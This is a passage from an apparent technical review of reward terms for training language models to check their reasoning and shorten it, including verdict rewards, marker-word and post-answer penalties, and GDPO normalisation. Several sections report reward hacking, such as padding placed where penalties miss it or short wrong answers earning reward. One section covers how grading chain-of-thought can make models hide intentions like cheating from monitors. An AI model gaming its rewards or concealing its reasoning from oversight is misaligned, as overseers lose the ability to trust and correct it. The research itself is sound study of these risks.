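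For proofs, the correct verdict is itself decided by a model. As the writer improved, the proof grader needed examples of harder proofs. Shao and colleagues had the proof grader analyse each new proof several times, and had the analysis grader check whether the reported faults were real. If the analysis grader confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received 1. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. In spot checks, the scores agreed well with experts' judgements, but if every analysis missed a fault, both the writer and the proof grader would be trained to treat the proof as sound.

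The writer's scores for its own proofs helped identify the better ones. On problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, Shao and colleagues ran 32 separate attempts per problem. In each attempt, the writer revised its proof until it gave itself full marks or had written eight versions. The final proof grader then scored the proofs. Those the writer had rated highest scored well above the average, and allowing more revisions raised the average. However, the writer had started training as a copy of an earlier grader, so it and the final grader may miss the same errors.

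Human experts graded the complete system's proofs, which was a more independent test. They found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. These results took a far larger search, which began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof and continued for up to 16 rounds.

Shao and colleagues report no run without the verdict term, so their results don't isolate its effect on length or proof quality. The design also favours length, because a one-word verdict would not meet the instructions. They call for an exceptionally comprehensive proof and a detailed account of its key steps, including why any step the writer had doubted is correct.

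### Rewarding each check along the way

In *S2r*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to check their own answers as part of their reasoning. After each attempt at a problem, the model judges whether its answer is right, then stops if it judges it right and tries again if not. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned three models on 3,000 to 5,000 examples of this pattern, then compared two rewards. One depended only on whether the last answer was right. The other scored every attempt and every check, giving +1 for a right answer or an accurate verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

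The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of maths problems.

| Model | After fine-tuning | Reward for the last answer | Reward for every attempt and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7% | 40.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 42.4% | 44.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3% | 62.4% | 62.0% |

Rewarding every check made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's verdicts more accurate than rewarding only the last answer did, but its answers were no better. Rewarding only the last answer more consistently improved two narrower measures, the share of wrong answers that the checks caught and the share of accepted answers that were right. Ma and colleagues suggest that rewarding every verdict promotes accuracy indiscriminately, whereas these two measures directly affect the final answer.

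Overall accuracy can even be higher for the kind of check that catches fewer wrong answers. Ma and colleagues compared checks that solve the problem again with checks that test the answer in other ways, such as working backwards. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B re-solved MATH-500 problems, its first verdict was correct for 91.2% of right answers and 56.7% of wrong ones. When it tested the answers in other ways, the figures were 82.8% and 68.0%.

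At these rates, re-solving gives more accurate verdicts than testing without re-solving whenever the model gets more than about 57.5% of its first answers right. A reward for accurate verdicts would then reinforce re-solving, even though re-solving misses more errors. If half the first answers were right, testing without re-solving would be slightly more accurate, at 75.4% against 73.9%. Ma and colleagues chose this method for their fine-tuning examples because its verdicts were less biased towards "correct".

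They measured effort by the number of attempts. The trained models made more attempts at hard problems than at easy ones. This count is only a rough guide to length, though, because a single attempt can be short or long.

### Training on verdicts alone

Rewarding a model only for its verdicts is a more direct test of what a verdict reward does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had three Qwen2.5 models answer maths questions and used an answer grader to label each answer right or wrong. They dropped questions on which every answer was wrong and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Each model then saw a question with one of its own answers, judged whether the answer was right, and earned a reward only if its verdict matched the label. For comparison, they trained copies of the models for the same 1,000 updates with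 a reward for right answers.

Answer accuracy and length in the table are averages over six sets of problems. Verdict accuracy comes from a separate test, in which the models judged solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size | Rewarded for | Answer accuracy | Tokens | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Answers | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B | Verdicts | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
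| 3B | Answers | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B | Verdicts | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | Answers | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B | Verdicts | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

On average, the models rewarded for verdicts solved about as many problems as those rewarded for solving them, and used far fewer tokens. But the results varied by benchmark. The 7B model trained on verdicts scored 3.8 points higher than its counterpart on MATH-500 and 6.4 points lower on the 2025 AIME.

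Chen and colleagues think the responses are shorter because the model learns to check when an error seems likely and to skip checks that would change nothing. The differences between models don't fit this explanation well. The 7B model had the largest difference in length, 74%, but its verdicts were only 0.7 points more accurate than its counterpart's. The 1.5B model had the smallest difference in length, 24%, but the largest in verdict accuracy, 16 points.

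Training on answers may have lengthened responses, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, while training on verdicts may have left them closer to their original length. The comparison doesn't include the untrained models' response lengths, so it can't distinguish this explanation from others. But it shows that a model can learn to give better verdicts without writing long solutions.

A test with planted mistakes gives better evidence of checking. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems and insert errors, then asked models to continue the solutions. The model trained on verdicts reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model or the one trained on answers. It had apparently learned something about noticing errors that helped it solve problems, although models generally catch planted errors more easily than their own.

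Alternating between the two kinds of training improved answer scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training on answers alone. Putting both rewards in the same update was less successful. It raised the 1.5B model's score by 0.9 points, made no difference for the 3B model and lowered the 7B model's score by 1.7 points.

In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a larger model that already wrote long chains of thought. They first trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B for 145 updates to judge solutions, some its own and some from another model, again with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They then trained it for 105 updates to solve problems, with a reward for right answers. They trained the comparison model to solve problems for all 250 updates. The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems.

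| Training | Answer accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.0% | 22,600 |
| Answers only | 76.1% | 23,400 |
| Verdicts only | 75.9% | 22,400 |
| Verdicts, then answers | 79.8% | 14,800 |
| A mixture of both, then answers | 79.7% | 16,400 |

Training on verdicts and then on answers gave the best accuracy and the shortest responses. Duo and colleagues report that responses were 42% shorter than with training on answers only. That figure averages the reductions on the five sets, while comparing the average lengths in the table gives 37%. Training on a mixture of judging solutions and solving problems worked almost as well, so the strict order seems to matter little in mathematics.

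After training on verdicts alone, responses were about as long as at the start. They became much shorter in the next stage, when the reward depended only on the answer. The earlier training must have changed how the model responded to the answer reward, but the experiment does not show how.

Duo and colleagues found that words such as "but", "wait" and "actually" became less common in the answer stage, both in number and as a share of the text. They suggest that the model had learned to check and correct internally, rejecting bad lines of reasoning without writing them out. However, they do not report the accuracy of its verdicts, and a model that had stopped checking would also use fewer of these words.

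One of their printed examples fits this less favourable interpretation. The task is to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The model trained only on answers finds (3, π/2) and properly checks it by substituting it back, getting 3 cos(π/2) = 0 and 3 sin(π/2) = 3, but it also adds a lot of padding about degrees and negative radii. The model trained first on verdicts gives the same answer with hardly any padding, but it also omits the check, which did no harm on a problem this easy.

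The model may also have learned a style from the judging stage. Its instructions were to "analyze concisely", and the solutions it judged were tidy final versions without the chain of thought. Duo and colleagues found that the starting model had more trouble predicting the text written during this stage, which is evidence that the style had changed.

Responses shortened most where the model made the fewest errors. On MATH-500, they became 71% shorter and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.2%. On problems from a 2025 Harvard–MIT competition, they became 24% shorter and accuracy rose from 60.8% to 70.0%. Outside mathematics, responses became longer and more accurate on logic puzzles and on a test of following instructions. Duo and colleagues suggest that these tasks need more explicit checks, but they did not count the checks in the responses.

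### A verdict that needs no text

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, obtained verdicts without asking the model to write them. Once the model has finished its response, they look at the probability it gives to a special token that it would otherwise never use. They convert this probability into a score:

$$v = \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi(z \mid x, y) - c\bigr)$$

Here π(z | x, y) is the probability of the special token z after question x and response y. For Qwen2.5-7B, β is 0.1 and c is −23, roughly the token's log-probability before training. The score is therefore 0 when the log-probability is −23 and 1 when it is −13. Training pushes the score towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. A score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "right".

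Even at −13, the token has a probability of about two in a million, so the model almost never writes it and the signal barely affects the text. Reading the verdict takes at most one extra token of computation. This is technically an extra term in the loss, not a reward, but it also trains the model to match the answer grader. Yang and colleagues gave right and wrong answers equal total weight, so the model couldn't do well by favouring whichever was more common.

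They also chose a measure that exposes such favouritism, which they call the F1 score. It is the harmonic mean of the verdicts' accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong ones, so a model that always gives the verdict "right" scores 0. The table compares LaSeR with ordinary GRPO on mathematics.

| Starting model | Training | Answer accuracy | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B-Short | GRPO | 30.8% | 51.0% |
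| OctoThinker-3B-Short | LaSeR | 32.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LaSeR | 42.7% | 79.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | GRPO | 45.0% | 38.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | LaSeR | 45.5% | 77.6% |

The models trained with ordinary GRPO had no training in giving verdicts and had to write them in reply to a prompt, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of reading the verdict from a token. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.6% when checking its own solutions, almost the same as the 80.0% that a separate reward model with 72 billion parameters got on them.

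Answers improved only slightly, even though verdicts improved a lot. Some of the improvement in answers may have come from another part of the method, which gives the model's own score a 10% weight in the advantage. Without that part, Qwen2.5-7B's answer accuracy was 41.1%, a little below ordinary GRPO, while its verdict F1 was 79.9%. Verdict F1 was lower outside mathematics, at 65% to 70% during training on general questions.

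LaSeR is the clearest evidence that a model's verdicts on its own answers can become more accurate with almost no extra text. The model does not test anything between finishing its answer and giving the verdict, so the verdict can only draw on what it worked out while writing the answer. A reward for accurate verdicts could likewise teach a model to report how likely its answer is to be right without making it check more. That would be enough to warn a user about a doubtful answer, but the model would still have to find the error before it could correct it.

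Developers could try to reward the written reasoning for contributing to the answer. In work from April 2026, researchers reward reasoning for its causal importance (how much the answer depends on it) and its sufficiency (whether it is enough to reach the answer). They worry that a model could satisfy the sufficiency reward by restating the question, since a capable reader could then solve the problem from the restatement. Under a reward for causal importance, a sound check of a right answer could look unimportant, because most checks don't change the answer.

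### Acting on the verdict

A model can write less if its verdict on its own solution is used to decide when to stop. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR*, trained Qwen3.5-2B to give a solution, a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1 in each turn. If the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85, a fixed rule ends the attempt. Otherwise the model sees its solution and verdict again and revises them, for up to ten turns.

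In training, every attempt lasted three turns. Let c be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verdict part of the reward begins with

$$0.5\,\bigl[1-(c-y)^2\bigr]$$

The model also gets 0.3c for correctly accepting an answer and 0.2 for correctly rejecting one, and loses 0.8c for accepting a wrong answer. With a confidence of 0.9 when it accepts an answer and 0.1 when it rejects one, it earns:

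| Answer | Model accepts it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.765 | 0.095 |
| Wrong | −0.625 | 0.695 |

By itself, the squared term gives the highest reward on average when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, but the other terms distort this. If the model accepts an answer whose real chance of being right is p, the stated confidence that maximises the reward for that turn is 2.1p − 0.8, within the limits of 0 and 1. The model would therefore get the most reward by stating at least 0.85, which is enough to stop, once p reached about 79%.

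In testing, the model was less reliable than that. It stopped early on 86.3% of problems, and on 29.9% of all problems it stopped early with a wrong answer. About 35% of its confident stops were therefore mistakes.

The verdict reward still helped. Average accuracy over seven problem sets was 56.3% with it and 52.8% without it, and the average number of turns was 2.99 rather than 3.13. The full method's accuracy varied by about 0.7 points over three training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The full method used about 8,560 tokens per problem, including text the model had to reread. That figure does not reflect the verdict reward alone, because the reward for solving problems also favoured shorter correct answers.

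Stopping at the right time mattered more than the number of turns. When Chen, Lin and Wang made the same trained model use a fixed number of turns on every problem, its best average accuracy was 45.0%. Later turns often replaced right answers with wrong ones. On GSM8K, the model found the right answer within ten turns for 92.5% of problems, but its tenth answer was right for only 73.6%. A verdict can therefore raise accuracy without uncovering an error, by stopping the model from revising a right answer.

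SVR's fixed rule guarantees that the verdict affects what happens next. An agent that chooses its own actions can judge its evidence correctly and then ignore that judgement, for example by admitting it has too little evidence and guessing anyway. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, which studies such agents, rewarding stated beliefs alone left accuracy almost unchanged (24.6% against 24.5%), while rewarding agents for acting on those beliefs raised it.

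## Can unwanted reasoning patterns be penalised without losing useful ones?

Developers also use reward terms to remove unwanted patterns from a chain of thought, such as words in the wrong language or excessive rechecking of the same answer. The side effects depend on how precisely they can define the pattern. Useless checks are hard to define because useful ones may have the same wording.

### Mixed languages

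Language mixing is the easiest unwanted pattern to define. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the target language, to the rest of the reward. If the target is English, a 1,000-word chain of thought with 50 Chinese words gets 0.95, and one entirely in English gets 1. This difference of 0.05 is small compared with the reward of 1 for a right answer, but it can decide the ranking when every answer to a question is right.

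The term should do little harm to checking, because a model can regroup a sum equally well in English or Chinese. The developers accepted a slight loss of coding accuracy because people prefer readable text.

They don't explain the loss. One possible cause is how words are counted. Keywords and variable names in programs are mostly English, so if the target language is Chinese and the word count includes code, drafting a solution in code lowers the score.

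Even this rule gives some reward for length. Adding 1,000 words of English padding to the mixed response would raise its score from 0.95 to 0.975, though a response already entirely in English would gain nothing.

### Penalising marker words

Nobody has an equally exact definition of excess reflection. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, use marker words as a stand-in. Their list has 13 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "verify", "check", "but" and "however". They call the method Adaptive Reflection and Length Coordinated Penalty (ARLCP), and it works as follows:

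1. The model writes 16 responses to a question, and the answer grader marks them.
2. A program counts the tokens and the markers in each response.
3. It compares each count with the mean μ and standard deviation s for the right answers to the same question. A sigmoid turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, f = σ((count − μ)/s).
4. It sets the weight of the marker penalty, α₁, at 0.05 for a response with up to 40 markers, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more than 80. The weight of the length penalty, α₂, is 0.2 − α₁.
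5. A wrong answer earns 0. A right answer earns

$$R = 1 - \alpha_1 f_{\text{markers}} - \alpha_2 f_{\text{length}}$$

6. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the average reward of the other 15.

Without the marker penalty, ARLCP reduces to Arora and Zanette's length reward. Both always give a right answer a higher reward than a wrong one. Yu and colleagues also avoid GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When they tried GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 65% shorter and its accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

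Step 4 is meant to adapt the penalty to a problem's difficulty, since models write more markers on harder problems. But the program counts markers in each response separately, so two responses to the same question can get different weights. The weight on markers also rises with the count, which seems to conflict with the stated aim of allowing more reasoning on hard problems. Step 3 probably protects reasoning on hard problems better. If the correct answers to a question average 100 markers, a response with 90 gets a smaller marker penalty than most of them.

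Oddly, the thresholds can also make adding a marker such as "wait" raise a response's reward. Suppose the right answers to a question average 60 markers, with a standard deviation of 20, and one response's length is one standard deviation above average. That response earns about 0.877 with 40 markers and 0.899 with 41.

Yu and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek models on mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five sets of problems rose by 5.8 points, and its responses became 53% shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.7 points, and its responses became 35% shorter. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 2.0 points on average, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 48.5% to 44.6%.

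They also removed parts of the reward in training the smallest model:

| Penalty | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Markers and length, weights as in step 4 | +5.8 | −53.1% |
| Markers and length, both weights fixed at 0.1 | +5.5 | −47.5% |
| Markers only | +5.6 | −29.6% |
| Length only, weight fixed at 0.05 | +1.4 | −58.1% |

Penalising length alone shortened responses most and improved accuracy least. Adding the marker penalty raised accuracy by more than four points and made responses only slightly longer, so removing the text that accompanies markers seems to harm accuracy less than removing an average sentence. Adapting the weights made little difference to accuracy.

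The size of the gains is harder to interpret. No run used the outcome reward alone, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary training. Responses were also limited to 16,000 tokens, and the original 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged over 12,000 on the AIME, so it must often have reached the limit. But the limit can't explain why the marker penalty did better than the length penalty, because responses under the length penalty were even shorter.

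Yu and colleagues offer less evidence that useful checks survived. They show that markers became rarer as accuracy rose, and give one example, a double sum whose answer is p − q. The original 7-billion-parameter model wrote 9,713 tokens with 115 markers. It found two conflicting results, tested them numerically and settled on the first. The trained model gave the same answer in 1,479 tokens with 8 markers, and still stopped twice to check its steps.

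Once training has penalised markers, counting them is a poor way to measure checking, because the model may have stopped checking or may be checking without using those words. In the example about primes, the penalty happens to rank the responses correctly, because the padding contains "wait" and "double-check" while the regrouped sum contains no marker. But the penalty would also apply to "But 1 is not a prime, so I should leave it out", which corrects the error that regrouping the sum could not reveal.

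### Penalising text after the answer has settled

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, use the position of the text instead of its vocabulary. Their Anchor-based Process Reward penalises only what the model writes after it has settled on an answer:

1. The model writes eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens each, and the answer grader marks them.
2. A program splits each finished chain of thought into sentences and finds those that contain the model's own final answer.
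3. It keeps a sentence only if it has a concluding word, such as "therefore" or "so", or if the next sentence has a checking word, such as "wait" or "verify". This helps to avoid mistaking a number in the working for the answer.
4. The earliest sentence left marks the point where the answer settled. If none is left, there is no penalty.
5. The program counts the tokens T from that point to the end of the chain of thought. A right answer earns 1 − βT, and a wrong one earns 0.
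6. The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, drops questions on which all eight answers are right or all are wrong, and updates the model on the rest.

The developers set β at 0.0002 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.0005 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Before training, about 1,400 tokens typically followed the settled answer. A correct answer followed by that much text earns 0.72 at the lower setting and 0.30 at the higher one. At the higher setting, 2,000 tokens after the answer cancel the whole reward.

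Here is how the two rules treat some sentences from the problem about primes:

| Text | Marker penalty | Settled-answer penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "But 1 is not a prime, so I should leave it out", during the working | Yes | No |
| "Wait, let me double-check that", after "So the total is 77" | Yes | Yes |
| "In a different order, 11 + 19 = 30…", after "So the total is 77" | No | Yes |
| Padding without marker words, during the working | No | No |

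A penalty on a word applies to every use of it, including uses that correct the working. A penalty based on position spares those corrections, but it applies to any check of a settled answer, even a sound one. ARLCP's separate length term applies to all four sentences.

The position rule also does not penalise a check that corrects the answer. If the model first writes 67, regroups the numbers and changes its answer to 77, the check comes before the answer settles at 77. Chang and colleagues expected such changes to be rare. In 95.8% of the smaller model's responses to MATH-500, the first complete answer matched the final one.

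### Did the position rule preserve reasoning?

Average accuracy over five sets of problems rose from 44.7% to 52.0% for the smaller model and from 55.2% to 61.6% for the larger, while average response length fell by 53% and 57% respectively. But most of the gain in accuracy may have come from responses finishing within the limit of 8,192 tokens. Before training, many of the smaller model's responses reached that limit, and some of these already contained the right answer.

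| Test set | Responses cut off before training | Cut off with the right answer already in the text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73% | 8% | 19.2% | 29.0% |
| AMC | 42% | 18% | 51.5% | 69.6% |
| MATH-500 | 7% | 2% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

The middle two columns are shares of all responses. On the AIME and AMC problems, accuracy rose by about as much as the share of unfinished responses that had already reached the answer. On MATH-500, finishing such responses could have added up to two points, but accuracy fell slightly. The model may have lost some useful reasoning there, though the difference is small.

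Chang and colleagues measured how much of the finished chains of thought came after the model had settled on an answer. In the smaller model, their averages imply that this part fell from about 1,320 tokens to 280. The text before that point also shrank, from about 2,030 tokens to 1,740, although it did not count towards the penalty. In the larger model, which had the stronger penalty, the earlier text shrank by almost 30%. These comparisons are rough because the trained models finished more of the hard problems.

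The earlier text could shrink because the penalty lowers the advantage of the whole response, including the working before the answer. If a model that checks each step also tends to recheck its answer, penalising the rechecks will make the earlier checks less likely too, as the covariance rule predicts. The repetition penalties of Yeo and colleagues and of RIVER act on the repeated tokens or turns themselves, which limits this effect. DAPO also penalises responses close to the length limit, so without a run that used DAPO alone, it isn't clear how much each penalty contributed.

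The position rule also compares poorly with DLER, which gives zero reward to any response over a fixed length. Chang and colleagues tested the published DLER models under the same conditions. At both sizes, DLER scored about three points higher with only 2% to 3% more tokens. In the smaller DLER model, 23% of the chain of thought came after the settled answer, compared with 14% under the position rule. The models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but it gives no sign that penalising text after the answer preserved more useful reasoning than a plain length limit.

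### A useful check that the position rule removes

The rule can remove a useful check because the model must decide whether to check before it knows the result. Suppose the model always writes "So the total is…" and then uses 100 tokens to regroup the numbers. If the first total is 77, which is correct, the answer has already settled, and the check lowers the reward by 0.05 at a β of 0.0005. If the first total is 67 because of an error and regrouping corrects it to 77, the response earns the full reward of 1.

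In the constructed example of 1,000 questions, 800 first answers are right, and the checks repair 20 wrong answers and spoil 8 right ones. At these rates, the checks add 0.012 to the average reward by improving accuracy. But they lower the reward by 0.05 in each of the 792 cases where they confirm a right answer, which reduces the average by about 0.040. The model therefore gets a higher average reward by stopping at the first total. The next time it mistakenly writes 67, it also stops there, without the check that would have caught the error.

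At these rates, a check raises the expected reward only if it takes fewer than about 30 tokens, or 76 with the weaker penalty. Dropping questions on which every answer is right removes some of the pressure against checking, mostly on the easiest questions. But with 80% accuracy and groups of eight, more than four groups in five contain a wrong answer and stay in the update. The model could also keep the check by regrouping the numbers before it announces a total, since the rule only counts text after that point. Padding placed there would escape the penalty too.

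### The objection to reading the chain of thought

The language reward, ARLCP and the position rule all require a program to read the chain of thought. Developers and outside researchers also read it, or have other models read it, to find out what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes out its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that omits it. Penalising a model for what it writes in the chain of thought can change what it writes without changing what it does.

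OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 for safer reinforcement learning recommend that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Previously, graders that contributed to the reward had access to the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's account of this lapse in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

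The objection is weaker against terms that use only overall length or a final verdict. A length penalty needs only a token count, and a program can compare a verdict with the truth without processing the reasoning. Similarly, the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* scored only the final summary, to minimise interference with the reasoning, although the harmlessness reward model evaluated the whole response.

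These terms still affect the chain of thought, because the update changes the probability of every token in the response, but they don't single out particular statements for reward or punishment. For the same reason, a length penalty that doesn't depend on content can't penalise the padding without also penalising the regrouped sum.

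## Can several reward terms be combined so that each changes only its target?

Developers who want more checking and less padding can combine a reward for checks with a length penalty and choose a weight for each. The right penalty can keep average length steady, but it also weakens the incentive to check. GRPO complicates this by rescaling the total reward within each group, which changes the weights the developers chose.

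### How GRPO undoes the weights

Suppose four responses to a question are all correct, and the developers add a small brevity bonus, meant only to break ties, that falls evenly from 0.003 for the shortest to zero for the longest. As with Kimi k1.5's length reward, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the bonus. In a group with two correct answers, two wrong ones and no bonus, the advantages are only +1 and −1. The shortest answer in the first group is therefore reinforced more strongly for being short than a correct answer in the second group is for being correct.

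In the mixed group, the same bonus would change the advantages by less than 0.01, as the developers intended. The chosen weight limits the bonus's effect on questions the model sometimes gets wrong, but not on questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EFRame*, describe this problem for length, format and other added rewards. When every answer in a group is wrong, training can still reward one for being short, and when every answer is right, it can still penalise one for being long. They warn that this leads to reward hacking, and reward only correctness where possible in their own training. They illustrate the problem but don't measure how much harm it does.

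In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with Arora and Zanette's length penalty at strengths of 0.2 and 0.01. On MATH-500, responses averaged 1,265 tokens with 60.5% accuracy at the higher strength, 1,349 tokens with 76.0% accuracy at the lower one, and 5,788 tokens with 87.2% accuracy under GRPO with no penalty. On the harder AIME problems, accuracy was about 41% in all three cases. The penalty that was 20 times weaker shortened MATH-500 responses almost as much, possibly because GRPO, as Li and colleagues define it, divides by the standard deviation, a step Arora and Zanette left out.

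Bian and colleagues give long right answers half the reward of short ones. To compute advantages, they divide by the number of right answers in the group, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight answers to a question are right and half are long, GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1, while their method gives about +0.03 and −0.03. This weakens the push for brevity on easy questions, but long right answers still have a negative advantage. Compared with GRPO's division, their method raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.4% to 82.2% but lowered it on the AIME from 35.4% to 28.8%. Responses were shorter on both sets, despite the weaker push for brevity on easy questions.

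### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, calculate a separate advantage for each reward and apply the weights afterwards. With two rewards, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i}-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i}-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward within the group. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the group of four right answers, correctness contributes nothing, and brevity contributes at most 1.34 times its weight. With a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.013. The final step multiplies advantages on all questions by the same factor, so brevity remains a tie-breaker.

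Separate normalisation also keeps some differences that GRPO loses. Suppose two responses are scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the worse response earns neither. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the better response earns one reward or both. GDPO gives −1 and +1 if the better response earns one, and −2 and +2 if it earns both.

GDPO can't separate two traits that always occur together. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. They say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages from the two rewards cancel exactly. If the first reward is for checking and the second for brevity, the two checked responses are long and the unchecked one is short. Unequal weights would produce an update, but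 it would increase both checking and length or reduce both.

GDPO can also exaggerate a rare difference within one reward. If 15 of 16 responses stay within a length limit, the other one receives a penalty of 3.87 times the length reward's weight, even if it is only one token over.

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation can work badly. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for the correctness of the call and a reward of 0 or 1 for its format. Averaged over five runs, 76.3% of responses had the right format under GRPO, 80.7% under GDPO, and none under GRPO without the division. The division may have helped the model learn the format by enlarging the smaller format reward whenever the calls were equally good.

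Their coding experiments come closer to testing whether a reward changes only its target. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct solutions under 4,000 tokens, then repeated the training with an extra reward for programs that run without errors. The table shows how the extra reward changed the results, using their published figures averaged over four sets of problems.

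| Change after adding the reward for error-free programs | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that crash or don't compile | −6.8 points | −6.9 points |
| Responses over the length limit | +3.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Test cases passed | +1.0 points | −1.5 points |

The reward reduced errors by the same amount with GRPO and GDPO. With GRPO, it also led to more long responses. GDPO avoided this on average, but the programs passed slightly fewer tests. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

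### Counting a term only when the answer is right

Separate normalisation doesn't stop a model from earning an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. Liu and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 1 point for a right answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. A wrong answer within the limit therefore earned as much as a right answer over it. The responses of a smaller model trained in a similar way met the limit within about 100 updates, while its accuracy fell. Halving the weight on length had little effect on how many of the larger model's responses exceeded the limit.

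A gate makes one reward depend on another. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is 1 for a response within the limit and 0 for a longer one, the gated reward is

$$R = c + w\,c\,b$$

With the gate, a short wrong answer earns no reward. REA-RL's revised length reward uses the same gate. Liu and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without the gate and averaged the results over five sets of problems.

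| Length reward | Algorithm | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over limit | Average accuracy | Average over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| For any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| For any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| For short right answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| For short right answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

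The gate raised average accuracy by 1.4 points under GDPO, but under GRPO it let more responses exceed the length limit without raising average accuracy. The gate and GDPO's separate normalisation seem to work better together, perhaps because the gate makes the length reward harder to earn and separate normalisation keeps that reward from dominating on questions the model always gets right.

The gate can still penalise a useful check. Suppose a group has two short right answers, one long right answer and one wrong answer, and w is 1. The rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 0, so the long right answer falls below the mean of 1.25. Its advantage is −0.30 under GRPO and −0.42 under GDPO. If the answer is long because it contains a sound check, training makes that check less likely.

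Developers could also give a bonus for checking only when the final answer is correct. RIVER's agent, by contrast, could earn the bonus in failed attempts. But a correct answer with a check that tested nothing would still earn the bonus, and a check that found an error the model couldn't repair would not.

### Multiplying instead of adding

A gate suits answers that are either right or wrong. For partial scores, Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a number that falls as the response gets longer. They call their method Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3):

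$$\hat R = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,L/\bar L}$$

Here L is the length of the response, L̄ is the average length in the group, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments α was 0.33, so a response of average length kept about 75% of its reward. DeepSeekMath-V2 also multiplies terms, so that an accurate verdict receives little reward without a sound analysis.

With an added length term, a given difference in length changes the reward by the same amount whether the answer is good or bad. With GR3, the change is proportional to R. Lowering the multiplier from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the reward by 0.09 for an answer with R = 0.9, but by only 0.02 for one with R = 0.2. A bad answer therefore gains little from being short, and one with R = 0 gains nothing. This works only if R is never negative. If a wrong answer had R = −1, making it longer would raise its reward from −0.8 to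 −0.7.

Multiplication still puts pressure on long right answers to easy questions. Suppose a share p of the answers in a group are right, with a reward of 1 each, and most are close to average length. A right answer has a negative advantage if its length relative to the average exceeds

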